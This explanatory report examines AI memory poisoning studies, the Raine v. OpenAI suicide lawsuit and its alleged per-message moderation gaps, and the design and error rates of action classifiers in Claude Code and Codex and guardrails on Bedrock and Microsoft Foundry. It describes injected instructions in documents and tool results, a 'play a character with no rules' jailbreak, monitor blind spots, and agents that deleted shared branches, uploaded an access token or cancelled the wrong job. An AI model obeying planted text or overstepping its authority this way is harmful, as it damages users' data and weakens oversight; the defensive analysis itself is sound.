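Across nine models, an average of 76.2% of answers to the advice questions were unsafe in the first round. With biased feedback, that share rose to 84.2% in the second round and 85.5% in the third. Without it, the share stayed about the same, at 77.5% and then 75.2%. Since the questions were the same in both versions, this is good evidence that biased feedback makes the problem worse. All nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, so rates for current models may differ.

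The comparison with no memory is more revealing. The table shows the share of unsafe answers without feedback.

| Model and type of task | Memory | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, advice | Without | 27.3% | 32.3% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, advice | With | 67.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, advice | Without | 50.5% | 71.7% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, advice | With | 85.2% | 91.7% | 89.8% |
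| Qwen3-32B, tools | Without | 78.3% | 83.1% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, tools | With | 77.1% | 86.9% | 89.2% |

Misleading memories made advice much less safe but made almost no difference on tasks with tools, where the rate of unsafe responses rose from round to round even without them. That increase can't be attributed to memory because, as with Enron, the later questions were different and apparently harder.

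Xie and colleagues also tried two remedies. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt lowered the first-round average for advice from 76.2% to 55.5%. Giving the models a tool to correct misleading memories lowered it to about 38%, though the models could also search the web in that version, which may explain part of the drop. On tasks with tools, the safety instructions did little and the correction tool usually helped only a little.

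### Recording where a memory came from

A model can correct a misleading memory more easily if it has a record of who wrote the memory and what it was based on. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every memory carry a provenance record, which traces it back to the event that created it. If software has summarized or merged the memory, the record must list every earlier version that contributed. An authorized auditor should be able to look up this history. To test a system, the auditor would compare its records with a known history and measure how many memories can be traced to their source.

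For the severance summary, the record would point to two emails about two other employees. The record wouldn't stop the assistant from promising £20,000, but software could use it to withhold the summary, and an investigator could use it to explain the mistake.

Lin and colleagues combine provenance with four other requirements. A system should check that a source has permission to add a memory, show each memory only to people entitled to see it, be able to restore an earlier state, and verify that deleted information is gone. The limit on who can see a memory is the most relevant to leaks between contexts. A note about one patient's diabetes may be accurate and come from a trusted doctor, so checking its origin would not reveal a problem. The software also has to check whether the answer will go to a different patient.

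With complete records, deleting one source can erase many memories. The survey describes LinEra, a system that also deletes every memory derived from a deleted source. When a model had summarized whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories. When it had summarized four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8%. Summarizing fewer turns at a time therefore makes it easier to remove one bad memory without losing many good ones.

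Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested a simpler form of provenance. Six models worked as office assistants over 60 simulated sessions, in which outside documents contained 150 false facts or instructions per model, meant to enter its memory. Without protection, between 2% and 93% of these later caused a wrong action. Labelling memories from outside documents as untrusted reduced the rate to 0% or 1% for four models, but left it at 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama 4 Maverick. When the software also prevented untrusted memories from starting an action without the user's approval, the rate fell to zero for five models. It was 4.7% for Llama because the simulated user approved one bad request in ten.

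This protection also affected honest users. With no attacker present, the models completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with 89% to 100% without it. The workload included 15 legitimate facts from outside documents, such as a supplier's new bank account, and each usually required one question or confirmation the first time an assistant needed it. That comes to about 14% of the 105 requests.

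Merging caused a further problem when the software showed labels without enforcing them. If a user confirmed a bank account, the system could merge that answer with an untrusted note on the same subject and label the result untrusted, so the assistant would ask again. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, 55 of 130 exchanges with the user were about something the user had already supplied. Motwani avoided this by keeping trusted and untrusted memories separate. The documents and the user were simulated, and the attacks didn't adapt to the defense, so real results could be worse.

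Provenance labels also made it possible to remove false memories afterwards. When Motwani withdrew the documents that had planted them, between 67% and 93% of the saved false memories remained in systems that hadn't recorded their sources, while none remained in systems with labels.

ChatGPT gives users limited information about the sources of its answers. Its memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and OpenAI says ChatGPT decides which of these details are relevant. Since January 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to see which past chats it used to answer a question, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*. This lets users spot an outdated chat and correct the answer, but seeing the sources comes too late if the answer has already revealed something to another person.

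## Warning signs spread over months of chats: Raine v. OpenAI

On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that ChatGPT's memory stored detailed information about him, while OpenAI's automated checks scored his messages one at a time and never stopped a conversation. Unlike the filter that apparently blocked Famulare's greeting because it reacted to too much context, these checks allegedly considered too little. The account of Adam's chats below comes from the family's allegations, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

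### Memory and moderation in the complaint

The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers at Edelson PC filed later that year, describes two systems that collected information about Adam. The first was ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI turned on by default and Adam left on. The complaint alleges that the memory stored his values, beliefs and tastes, and that the model, GPT-4o, used them to write replies that kept him engaged. The memory allegedly also recorded that he was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline".

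The second was a moderation classifier, which allegedly gave every message and image a probability score for self-harm and other categories.

| Alleged result for Adam's messages | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged with a score above 50% | 181 |
| Flagged with a score above 90% | 23 |
| Flagged per week, December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged per week, April 2025 | More than 20 |

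According to the complaint, a classifier gave a 0% self-harm risk score to a photograph Adam Raine sent on the day he died, although months of earlier messages made its meaning clear. The complaint also alleges that the model's reply acknowledged what he was asking. If so, the model used context that the classifier lacked.

The complaint presents these figures as what OpenAI's own systems recorded, but the passage reporting them doesn't explain how the lawyers got them. They may come from OpenAI's records, or the lawyers may have run the saved chats through OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier offered to developers. If the lawyers used the API, the figures would show what the classifier could have detected, but not what OpenAI had on file while Adam was alive.

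### Why no flag led to intervention

According to the complaint, OpenAI could have ended dangerous conversations, directed Adam to help or sent his messages to a human reviewer, but chose not to. The complaint notes that ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted text. Those refusals support the claim that OpenAI could have made the model refuse, but they don't show that OpenAI was already ending conversations about other subjects. In one of the complaint's examples, ChatGPT declines to make an image and then offers to help with something else.

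In the complaint, the family also blames OpenAI's instructions to the model. Until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines listed self-harm among the subjects ChatGPT should refuse. OpenAI then replaced them with the Model Spec, which instructed ChatGPT to offer crisis resources but not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section about taking extra care. The new version still instructed the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. The family argues that the model couldn't reliably avoid doing so while keeping the conversation going.

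OpenAI gave a different explanation on the day the family sued. In a statement quoted in the complaint, it acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* reports that the company also acknowledged that its classifier sometimes underestimates how serious a message is. The family calls the explanation about long conversations a distraction and alleges that ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange.

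A narrow scope could explain the 0% score for the photograph, but not why nothing happened after 23 messages scored above 90%, since those stood out without any context. If the figures are right, OpenAI's system missed some warning signs and failed to act on others it had detected.

OpenAI's testing may have hidden the problem. The complaint cites results that OpenAI published alongside GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o correctly handled 100% of requests for self-harm instructions in one test, which the complaint infers used single prompts, but only 73.5% in a test with multi-turn conversations. The multi-turn test may also have contained harder requests, so conversation length might not explain the whole gap.

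### How a trend can stay under the threshold

Suppose a classifier scores each message from 0 to 1 and flags anything above 0.50. This invented series shows one user's highest score in each of eight weeks.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Flagged | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

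The classifier flags none of this user's eight messages, although the score more than quadruples. Whether it flags a message depends only on that message's score, so it would also flag none of them if the scores came in reverse order and the user were getting better.

A system that keeps the scores can compare recent weeks with earlier ones:

change = average of the last four weeks − average of the four before

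Here the change is 0.38 − 0.17 = 0.21, so a trend rule that raises an alarm at 0.15 would catch it. The change for the user who is getting better is −0.21, which raises no alarm. Lowering the message threshold to 0.28 would catch the first user in week 5, but it would also flag a novelist whose dark plot scores 0.35 every week. The trend rule would not flag the novelist, because the change is zero.

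ChatGPT's memory doesn't solve this problem by itself. If the classifier checks only one message at a time, it doesn't see the memories. Even if it did, a list of facts and preferences contains no scores to compare, and undated notes can't show whether someone is getting worse.

The complaint alleges that Adam's use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. If he sent 30 messages a day when the classifier was flagging 2.5 a week, it flagged about 1.2% of them. At 300 messages a day and 20 flags a week, the share would be about 1.0%. A monitor that tracked only the share of flagged messages would have missed the eightfold rise in their number.

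### Design defect or misuse

According to the complaint, California law treats a product's design as defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The family argues that GPT-4o fails both tests. They also accuse OpenAI of negligence and of failing to warn users and parents. The amended complaint alleges "intentional misconduct" instead of the original's "reckless indifference", according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. The family is seeking damages and court-ordered changes, including age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

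In its November 25, 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that he had also told ChatGPT he repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted.

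OpenAI also blames misuse. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) reports that the company cited its terms of use, which forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to bypass its protections or use it for self-harm. OpenAI also argues that the claims are barred by Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. It's disputed whether that protection covers text written by a company's own model. Futurism quotes the filing as attributing the harm to misuse "in whole or in part", which leaves room for other causes.

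The 100 referrals are evidence that the safeguards often worked, but also that the product detected a danger more than 100 times, which makes it harder to explain why nothing further happened. OpenAI also describes Adam's use as "unforeseeable", but its terms of use forbid that use, so it must have foreseen that people would use ChatGPT this way.

The family cites ChatGPT's memory both as part of the alleged defect, because it helped make ChatGPT seem like a confidant, and as evidence that the product held enough information to recognize an emergency. The strict liability claim over the design doesn't require proof that OpenAI knew about Adam. The company's knowledge matters more to the negligence claims, which depend on what it could foresee, and to the family's request for punitive damages, which alleges that OpenAI consciously disregarded users' safety.

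In a separate case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This argument would be harder to make for a company that keeps notes on warning signs. If companies were liable only for dangers they had noticed, they would have a reason not to look. A design claim avoids that problem, because the family can argue that failing to look was itself a defect.

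The provider was responsible for mistaken blocks because it could see the scores and controlled the threshold. The same reasoning applies to missed warnings, but in this case Adam's parents couldn't see the conversations, so they had no way to correct the mistake.

### Where the case stands

On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped Raine with eleven other lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a coordinating judge could take over, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order re* (2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and Matthew Raine opposed it. The lawyers who requested it wrote that all eight cases in their request blamed features such as a memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details". The court's view of memory could therefore affect many families besides the Raines.

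By August, Judge Ethan Schulman had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. The approval did not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

The number of cases is still growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four private lawsuits filed on October 14. The advocacy group behind these lawsuits expects them to join the coordinated cases. Eight state attorneys general announced their own lawsuits the same day, accusing OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims.

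### Safety summaries

OpenAI first changed how ChatGPT responds to distress. It reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to the default model. The update reduced responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards by 65% to 80%.

OpenAI's safety systems now also carry context from one conversation to another. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 14, 2026) introduces "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT can then calm the conversation, withhold dangerous details or direct the user to help. The summaries are separate from the memory that personalizes answers.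 OpenAI may later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations. The table shows how much the rate of safe responses improved.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The announcement doesn't give the starting rates or specify whether these are relative improvements. If they are, a 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. The first would leave four times as many unsafe responses as the second.

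In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note could make ChatGPT unnecessarily cautious in one conversation after another. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without summaries. But this overall result could hide bad experiences among the few people with a false note, just as Anthropic's average fallback rate could hide users who were blocked in every session.

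OpenAI says it keeps the summaries for "a limited time" but doesn't say how long, who can see them, or whether users can read, correct or delete them.

### The privacy objection

Many people who confide in a chatbot would not want a company to keep notes on their suicidal thoughts. The notes are sensitive health information, and they could be wrong, leak or end up in court. OpenAI submitted transcripts of Adam's chats to the court under seal. By December 2025, his family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, according to OpenAI (2025). People who know about the notes may also stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, which would give ChatGPT fewer chances to direct them to help.

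Monitoring is especially difficult with children. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states suing OpenAI accuse it of failing to protect children and of collecting their data without proper consent. Better monitoring might address the first accusation but add to the second.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that ChatGPT already keeps personal history to tailor its answers. A short, temporary note with a single purpose adds relatively little to that record. It's also hard to defend using a teenager's history to make replies more engaging but not to recognize that he is in danger. This argument is weaker for people who have turned memory off, and OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement whether safety summaries still cover them.

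How much monitoring intrudes on privacy also depends on what happens after an alarm. If ChatGPT only answers more carefully, nobody else needs to learn about the user's state of mind. Suppose 500 people in a million are in serious danger, and a monitor finds 400 of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. About 10,000 people would get needlessly cautious answers, which may be acceptable. Sending the police to 10,000 homes by mistake would be much harder to justify. According to Briefly, OpenAI said in August 2025 that it didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Its parental controls also don't let parents read a teenager's conversations.

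Deleting notes quickly protects privacy but makes slow changes harder to detect. If the system in the earlier example kept only the last four weeks, it could compare weeks 7 and 8 only with weeks 5 and 6. The change would be about 0.11 (0.44 − 0.33), which is too small to raise the alarm. One compromise would be to delete the notes but keep one dated score per week. The scores would still be sensitive, but they would reveal much less than notes about what the person had written.

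## Claude Code's auto mode: a filter that reads only user messages and tool calls

OpenAI's moderation system allegedly missed Adam Raine's warning signs because it scored each message separately. Anthropic deliberately narrowed the scope of one of its filters, the classifier that reviews what Claude Code does on a user's computer.

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic argues that people who see many of them stop paying close attention. Some users turned the requests off and let Claude do anything. Auto mode is a compromise in which a classifier approves or blocks actions instead of the user. Anthropic released a preview on March 24, 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026), and began making auto mode the default in August. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design.

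Auto mode's classifier looks for actions the user didn't authorize, while the filters on Fable 5 look for dangerous subjects in everything the model reads. In two incidents at Anthropic, Claude was trying to help when it deleted shared branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and when it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The classifier runs only when Claude proposes an action, so it wouldn't run on a greeting like Famulare's, which the biology filter would still check.

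### What reaches the classifier

Most actions don't go through the classifier. Claude Code runs tools that only read or search without review, and it also allows edits to files in the project folder, which the user can undo. It sends most other actions to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to connectors.

In the March design, the classifier received the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic removed Claude's prose and the tool results.

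Tool results can contain hostile text, such as a web page with instructions aimed at the model. The classifier never reads tool results, so this text can't influence it directly. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs to see them. If Claude tries to send passwords to an outside address that the user never mentioned, the classifier should block the attempt, whatever prompted it. Hostile text can still influence Claude, so a separate probe checks tool results and adds a warning to Claude's context if a result looks like an attempt to take control.

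Claude's prose could lead the classifier to make a bad decision. For example, Claude might wrongly write that the user had already approved a deletion or that a server belonged to the user. Without these explanations, the classifier has to judge the action itself.

Anthropic also tried adding both Claude's prose and the tool results, which made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for Claude's framing. The first explanation fits the *LongGuard* results, in which harmless text made guard models miss harmful passages. Anthropic describes adding the prose and tool results together, so the result doesn't show which one caused the decline. A version that read only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

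When Claude delegates part of a task to a second agent, Claude's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so everything in them would look authorized to the classifier. The classifier therefore checks the delegated task before Claude hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's real messages.

### Two stages and their error rates

The first stage is instructed to block when in doubt and gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning. If it flags the action, the second stage reads the same text and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so only a few require reasoning.

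Anthropic published these error rates for the March version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

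The system blocks an action only if both stages object:

P(block) = P(first stage flags) × P(second stage agrees, given a flag)

The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms on harmless actions (from 8.5% to 0.4%). It also removes about 11% of the correct flags on the 52 real dangerous actions (from 93.4% to 83%). A mistaken flag from the first stage has no further effect once the second stage removes it, unlike in Constitutional Classifiers++, where a high probe score also pushes the final verdict toward a block.

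The 17% represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorize Claude to overwrite the history of a shared branch. The classifier saw the user's words but misjudged them, so letting it read more might not have helped.

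If errors were independent, a 0.4% rate of mistaken blocks per action would give a session with 200 reviewed actions a 55% chance of at least one. Auto mode returns the refusal to Claude, which usually finds another way to continue. A mistaken block therefore tends to require one retry, whereas Loukides lost the use of a whole session. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

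Whether these rates are acceptable depends on how carefully the user would have checked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers who had already seen 50 or more requests rejected only about 5%. Because this was a test environment, the testers may have been less careful than developers protecting their own code. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

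### A harmless request that the classifier can't verify

Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier can't tell whether Claude found job "abc123" in a tool result or made it up. Suppose a researcher on a shared computing cluster types "Cancel my job." Claude lists the running jobs, finds that only abc123 belongs to the researcher, and issues a command to cancel it. The table compares this with a case where Claude picks the wrong job.

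| Case | What the job list shows | What the classifier reads | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | abc123 is the researcher's only job | "Cancel my job" and Claude's commands | Allow |
| Harmful | abc123 belongs to a colleague | The same text | Block |

The classifier has no basis for treating the two cases differently. After a similar incident, in which Claude chose the job with the closest name, Anthropic designed auto mode to block such actions. The researcher therefore gets a false positive that the classifier could have avoided if it had seen the job list. If 95 of 100 such requests were harmless, blocking them all would cause 95 unnecessary interruptions and save five jobs. This may be worthwhile if a job has been running for days and the interruption takes a few seconds.

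The researcher can lift the block by typing "Cancel job abc123", which puts the missing fact in a message that the classifier reads. A general statement such as "you can cancel jobs" is not specific enough. For some blocks, Claude can supply the missing fact itself. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the classifier blocks a command to delete a folder because the command refers to the folder by a variable whose value the classifier can't see. Claude can retry the command with the full path written out, so that the classifier can judge what the command would delete.

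Auto mode's notices are more useful than those for biology or cybersecurity blocks. Users can look up the blocked command, often with the name of the rule it matched, such as "Data Exfiltration", and tell Claude to try again. Anthropic can be this specific because auto mode mainly protects users from Claude's mistakes and from hostile text, whereas a biology filter has to treat the user as a possible attacker.

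The classifier can also miss a danger because of text it doesn't see. It assumes that a code repository is private unless it has evidence otherwise, so it may let Claude put confidential material there. If Claude runs a command whose output shows that the repository is public, the classifier sees the command but not the output. Anthropic's configuration guide suggests that users say in a message when a repository is public.

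Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. Developers can also attach notes to tool results for the classifier to read. In tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier missed 12% of artificial attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Anthropic mainly added context, such as whether a repository was public, but it also added rules about handling data, so the context may not account for the whole improvement.

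These additions keep most of the benefit of a narrow scope because trusted software selects a few facts for the classifier. Passing along every tool result would also show the classifier whatever a stranger had written on a web page.

### Project instructions and memories

According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, the classifier now reads CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions that Claude Code loads. A rule such as "never force push" therefore applies to both Claude and the classifier. A colleague may have written the file, so the classifier can react to text that the user didn't type.

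Anthropic doesn't list saved memories among the classifier's inputs. This should help with the overly broad notes that Liang and colleagues found models writing for themselves. A note saying Claude needn't ask for confirmation could still lead it to attempt a risky action, but the classifier wouldn't treat the note as the user's permission.

The same omission can hide a user's restrictions from the classifier. If a user told Claude to leave a database alone and Claude saved that as a memory, the classifier wouldn't see the instruction in a later session. The user could put the instruction in CLAUDE.md or, for a firmer guarantee, write a deny rule, which blocks matching commands without relying on a model's judgment. Even within a session, the classifier can lose an instruction such as "don't push" if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that contained it.

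Anthropic's list covers only the review requests that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now do the review as part of the main model's requests, and the inputs may differ.

Broader safety filters can also interfere with auto mode. If a separate safety check refuses the classifier's request, Claude Code blocks the action even though the classifier hasn't judged it. A CLAUDE.md file full of security terms might therefore cause Claude Code to block a harmless command that the classifier would have allowed.

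### What OpenAI's reviewer in Codex reads

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can run commands and edit certain files. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a second Codex agent can review the request in place of the user.

OpenAI's reviewer for Codex reads more than Anthropic's classifier. According to *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically receives the user's messages, the updates that Codex shows the user, relevant tool calls and their results, and the proposed action. OpenAI withholds only the model's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts, though it rarely does.

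In the job example, the Codex reviewer could read the list and allow the researcher's request. But it would also read any hostile text in the tool results and any mistaken claims in Codex's updates, risks that Anthropic's design avoids.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reviewer's workload with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox and sent 720 for review. The reviewer denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

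The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, while Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of 52 real cases. These figures can't show which scope works better, because the tests differed and artificial cases may be easier to recognize.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on the same 72 attack scenarios, with ten attempts per scenario. Anthropic reports that no attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's reviewer. With these protections off, the success rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap therefore came from the underlying models, so the test provides little evidence about what a reviewer should read. Both companies warn that their reviewers can make mistakes and don't guarantee security.

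### The July 2026 regression

Vaughan (2026), in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, writes that version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line program, released on July 9, included new instructions for the reviewer, which OpenAI also calls Guardian. The change reportedly caused the reviewer to flag normal code uploads to private repositories as attempts to steal data. The reviewer also reportedly mistook the routine publishing of software packages for attacks.

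OpenAI reversed the change in version 0.144.2 on July 13. In the release note, as Vaughan quotes it, OpenAI confirms that it rolled back a "prompting regression" but doesn't mention private repositories. For that detail, Vaughan cites the release notes for version 0.144.0, but users discovered the fault after that release, so it would be surprising to find it described there. The rollback is therefore better supported than the account of what went wrong.

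Vaughan blames the wording of the new instructions. According to the release note, OpenAI also restored the earlier "request format" and "tool behavior", so the update may have changed what the reviewer received or could look up. Without a test that varied only the instructions, it isn't clear which change caused the false positives.

The reviewer is separate from OpenAI's cybersecurity filter. According to Vaughan, OpenAI's verification program for security professionals relaxes that filter but doesn't cover the reviewer, so the reviewer would still have blocked an upload by a verified user.

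Auto mode can make a similar mistake. It now allows ordinary uploads to the repository where Claude is working, but treats other destinations as external unless the user names them or adds them to a trusted list. Without that step, it may block a developer from uploading code to a second private repository at the same company. Anthropic describes uploads to a user's own repositories as one of the most common false positives and recommends listing the organization's code-hosting accounts first.

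Vaughan argues that no tests can guarantee that new instructions will improve a reviewer in every case. But a company can run the old and new versions on saved examples of ordinary work and check each type of action separately, because a sharp rise in blocked uploads might barely change the overall approval rate.

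## Marking which parts of a request a filter checks: Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft

Anthropic decides what auto mode's classifier reads. On Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry, two platforms that offer models from several companies, developers can choose what some filters check. A developer can have a filter check the user's question but skip the memories around it, which would prevent blocks like the one Famulare suspected. The developer is then responsible for any content the filter skips.

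These settings apply to Amazon's and Microsoft's own filters. They presumably don't change what a model maker's filters read, such as Anthropic's biology classifier.

### Marked text in Amazon Bedrock

Amazon calls its filters guardrails. A developer can configure one to detect hate, violence, personal information, attempts to manipulate the model, or chosen words and topics. *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, explains how guardrails work with Converse, Bedrock's interface for conversations. The developer can mark text for checking by putting it in the guardContent field. If any message contains marked text, the guardrail skips the unmarked text in every message. It checks the system prompt only if the developer has marked text there too.

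| Text | Nothing marked | Only the latest message marked |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Skipped | Skipped |
| Earlier messages | Checked | Skipped |
| Latest message | Checked | Checked |
| Tool descriptions, tool inputs and tool results | Skipped | Skipped |
| The model's reply | Checked | Checked |

AWS says that the guardrail skips unmarked text entirely, but in at least one AWS example, a filter for the word "background" still catches that word there.

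So whether the guardrail checks a memory or a web page depends on where the application puts it. The guardrail skips a memory in an unmarked system prompt but checks the same memory in an unmarked user message. It skips a web page that arrives as a tool result but checks one that the software pastes into a message.

This guardrail would not block a greeting because of a disease database's description, but it would also miss the altered tool description in Microsoft's invoice scenario. Marking only the latest message would help someone in Loukides's position, because the guardrail would no longer recheck the text that triggered the first block.

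Bedrock's InvokeModel interface has a different default. According to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, developers mark the text to be checked with tags in the prompt. If they add no tags, the guardrail checks the whole prompt, including any system instructions. The filter for prompt attacks works only with tags, so a developer who turns it on without adding tags apparently gets no protection from it.

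AWS gives several reasons for checking only part of a request. The developer wrote the system prompt, search results may come from trusted sources, and the guardrail may already have checked the earlier turns. Checking less text is also faster and cheaper. The reason about trusted sources applies to a company's own manuals but not to a page from the open web.

Developers can see how much of a request the guardrail checked. In one of AWS's examples, an unmarked instruction comes before the marked request, "Create a playlist of heavy metal songs." The log, which AWS calls a trace, records that the guardrail checked 39 of 72 characters and blocked the request under a topic named "Heavy metal". For personal information, the trace also includes the exact words the filter detected. These details are more specific than the refusal categories Anthropic sends to developers, but the user sees only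 a message the developer wrote in advance.

Some companies run a gateway, a program that passes requests between their applications and a model. The gateway can also change which parts of a request get checked. Agentgateway sends the system prompt, message text and tool results to a Bedrock guardrail by default. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway that can send either the user's text alone or the full exchange. Two applications could use the same guardrail and get different verdicts on the same request if their gateways send it different parts.

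A company may also worry that its developers mark too little of a request for checking. For guardrails that an organization enforces, AWS's *SelectiveContentGuarding* lists two modes, "selective" and "comprehensive", and the mode can differ between user messages and system prompts. The names suggest that the comprehensive mode checks everything, whatever the developer has marked.

### Microsoft's tests for prompts and documents

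Microsoft's Prompt Shields detects attempts to manipulate a model, whatever the subject. It uses one test for the user's prompt and another for documents written by outsiders. The prompt test detects users who try to get around the rules, for example by telling the model to play a character who has no rules. The document test detects hidden instructions, such as a sentence in a file that tells the assistant to announce a security breach on the company's blog.

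The separation is useful because where a sentence appears can determine whether it is suspicious. "Post an update on our company blog" is an ordinary request from an employee, but it is suspicious in a web page. A page about infectious diseases should pass the document test if it contains no instructions.

When a developer sends a request directly to a model, Microsoft's filters check the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, according to Microsoft's documentation for its older Foundry portal. Prompt Shields is optional, and its document test runs only on text that the application places between special markers. Without these markers, a web page pasted into the user's message may be judged as the user's own words.

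Agents need more checks because they also exchange text with tools. Microsoft lets developers place guardrails at four points.

| Point | What the guardrail scans | Available for |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The prompt sent to the model or agent | Models, and agents in preview |
| Tool call | The chosen tool and the data the agent is about to send it | Agents only, in preview |
| Tool response | Everything the tool sends back | Agents only, in preview |
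| Output | The final answer to the user | Models, and agents in preview |

Microsoft introduced guardrails for agents in 2025 and still labelled them a preview in June 2026. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) doesn't include them in its opening list of features that became generally available in November. The list puts guardrails with custom rules in private preview. Microsoft doesn't label the basic prompt and document tests for models a preview, nor does AWS label marked text in Bedrock as one.

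A guardrail on tool responses can catch hidden instructions before the agent saves them to its memory, but turning it on has no effect for tools that don't support it. Microsoft lists eight tools that do, including Azure AI Search and Browser Automation, and MCP servers are not among them.

A mistaken block is also disruptive, because the agent stops whenever the guardrail flags a tool call and doesn't continue until the user sends another message. In auto mode, Claude can usually try another way.

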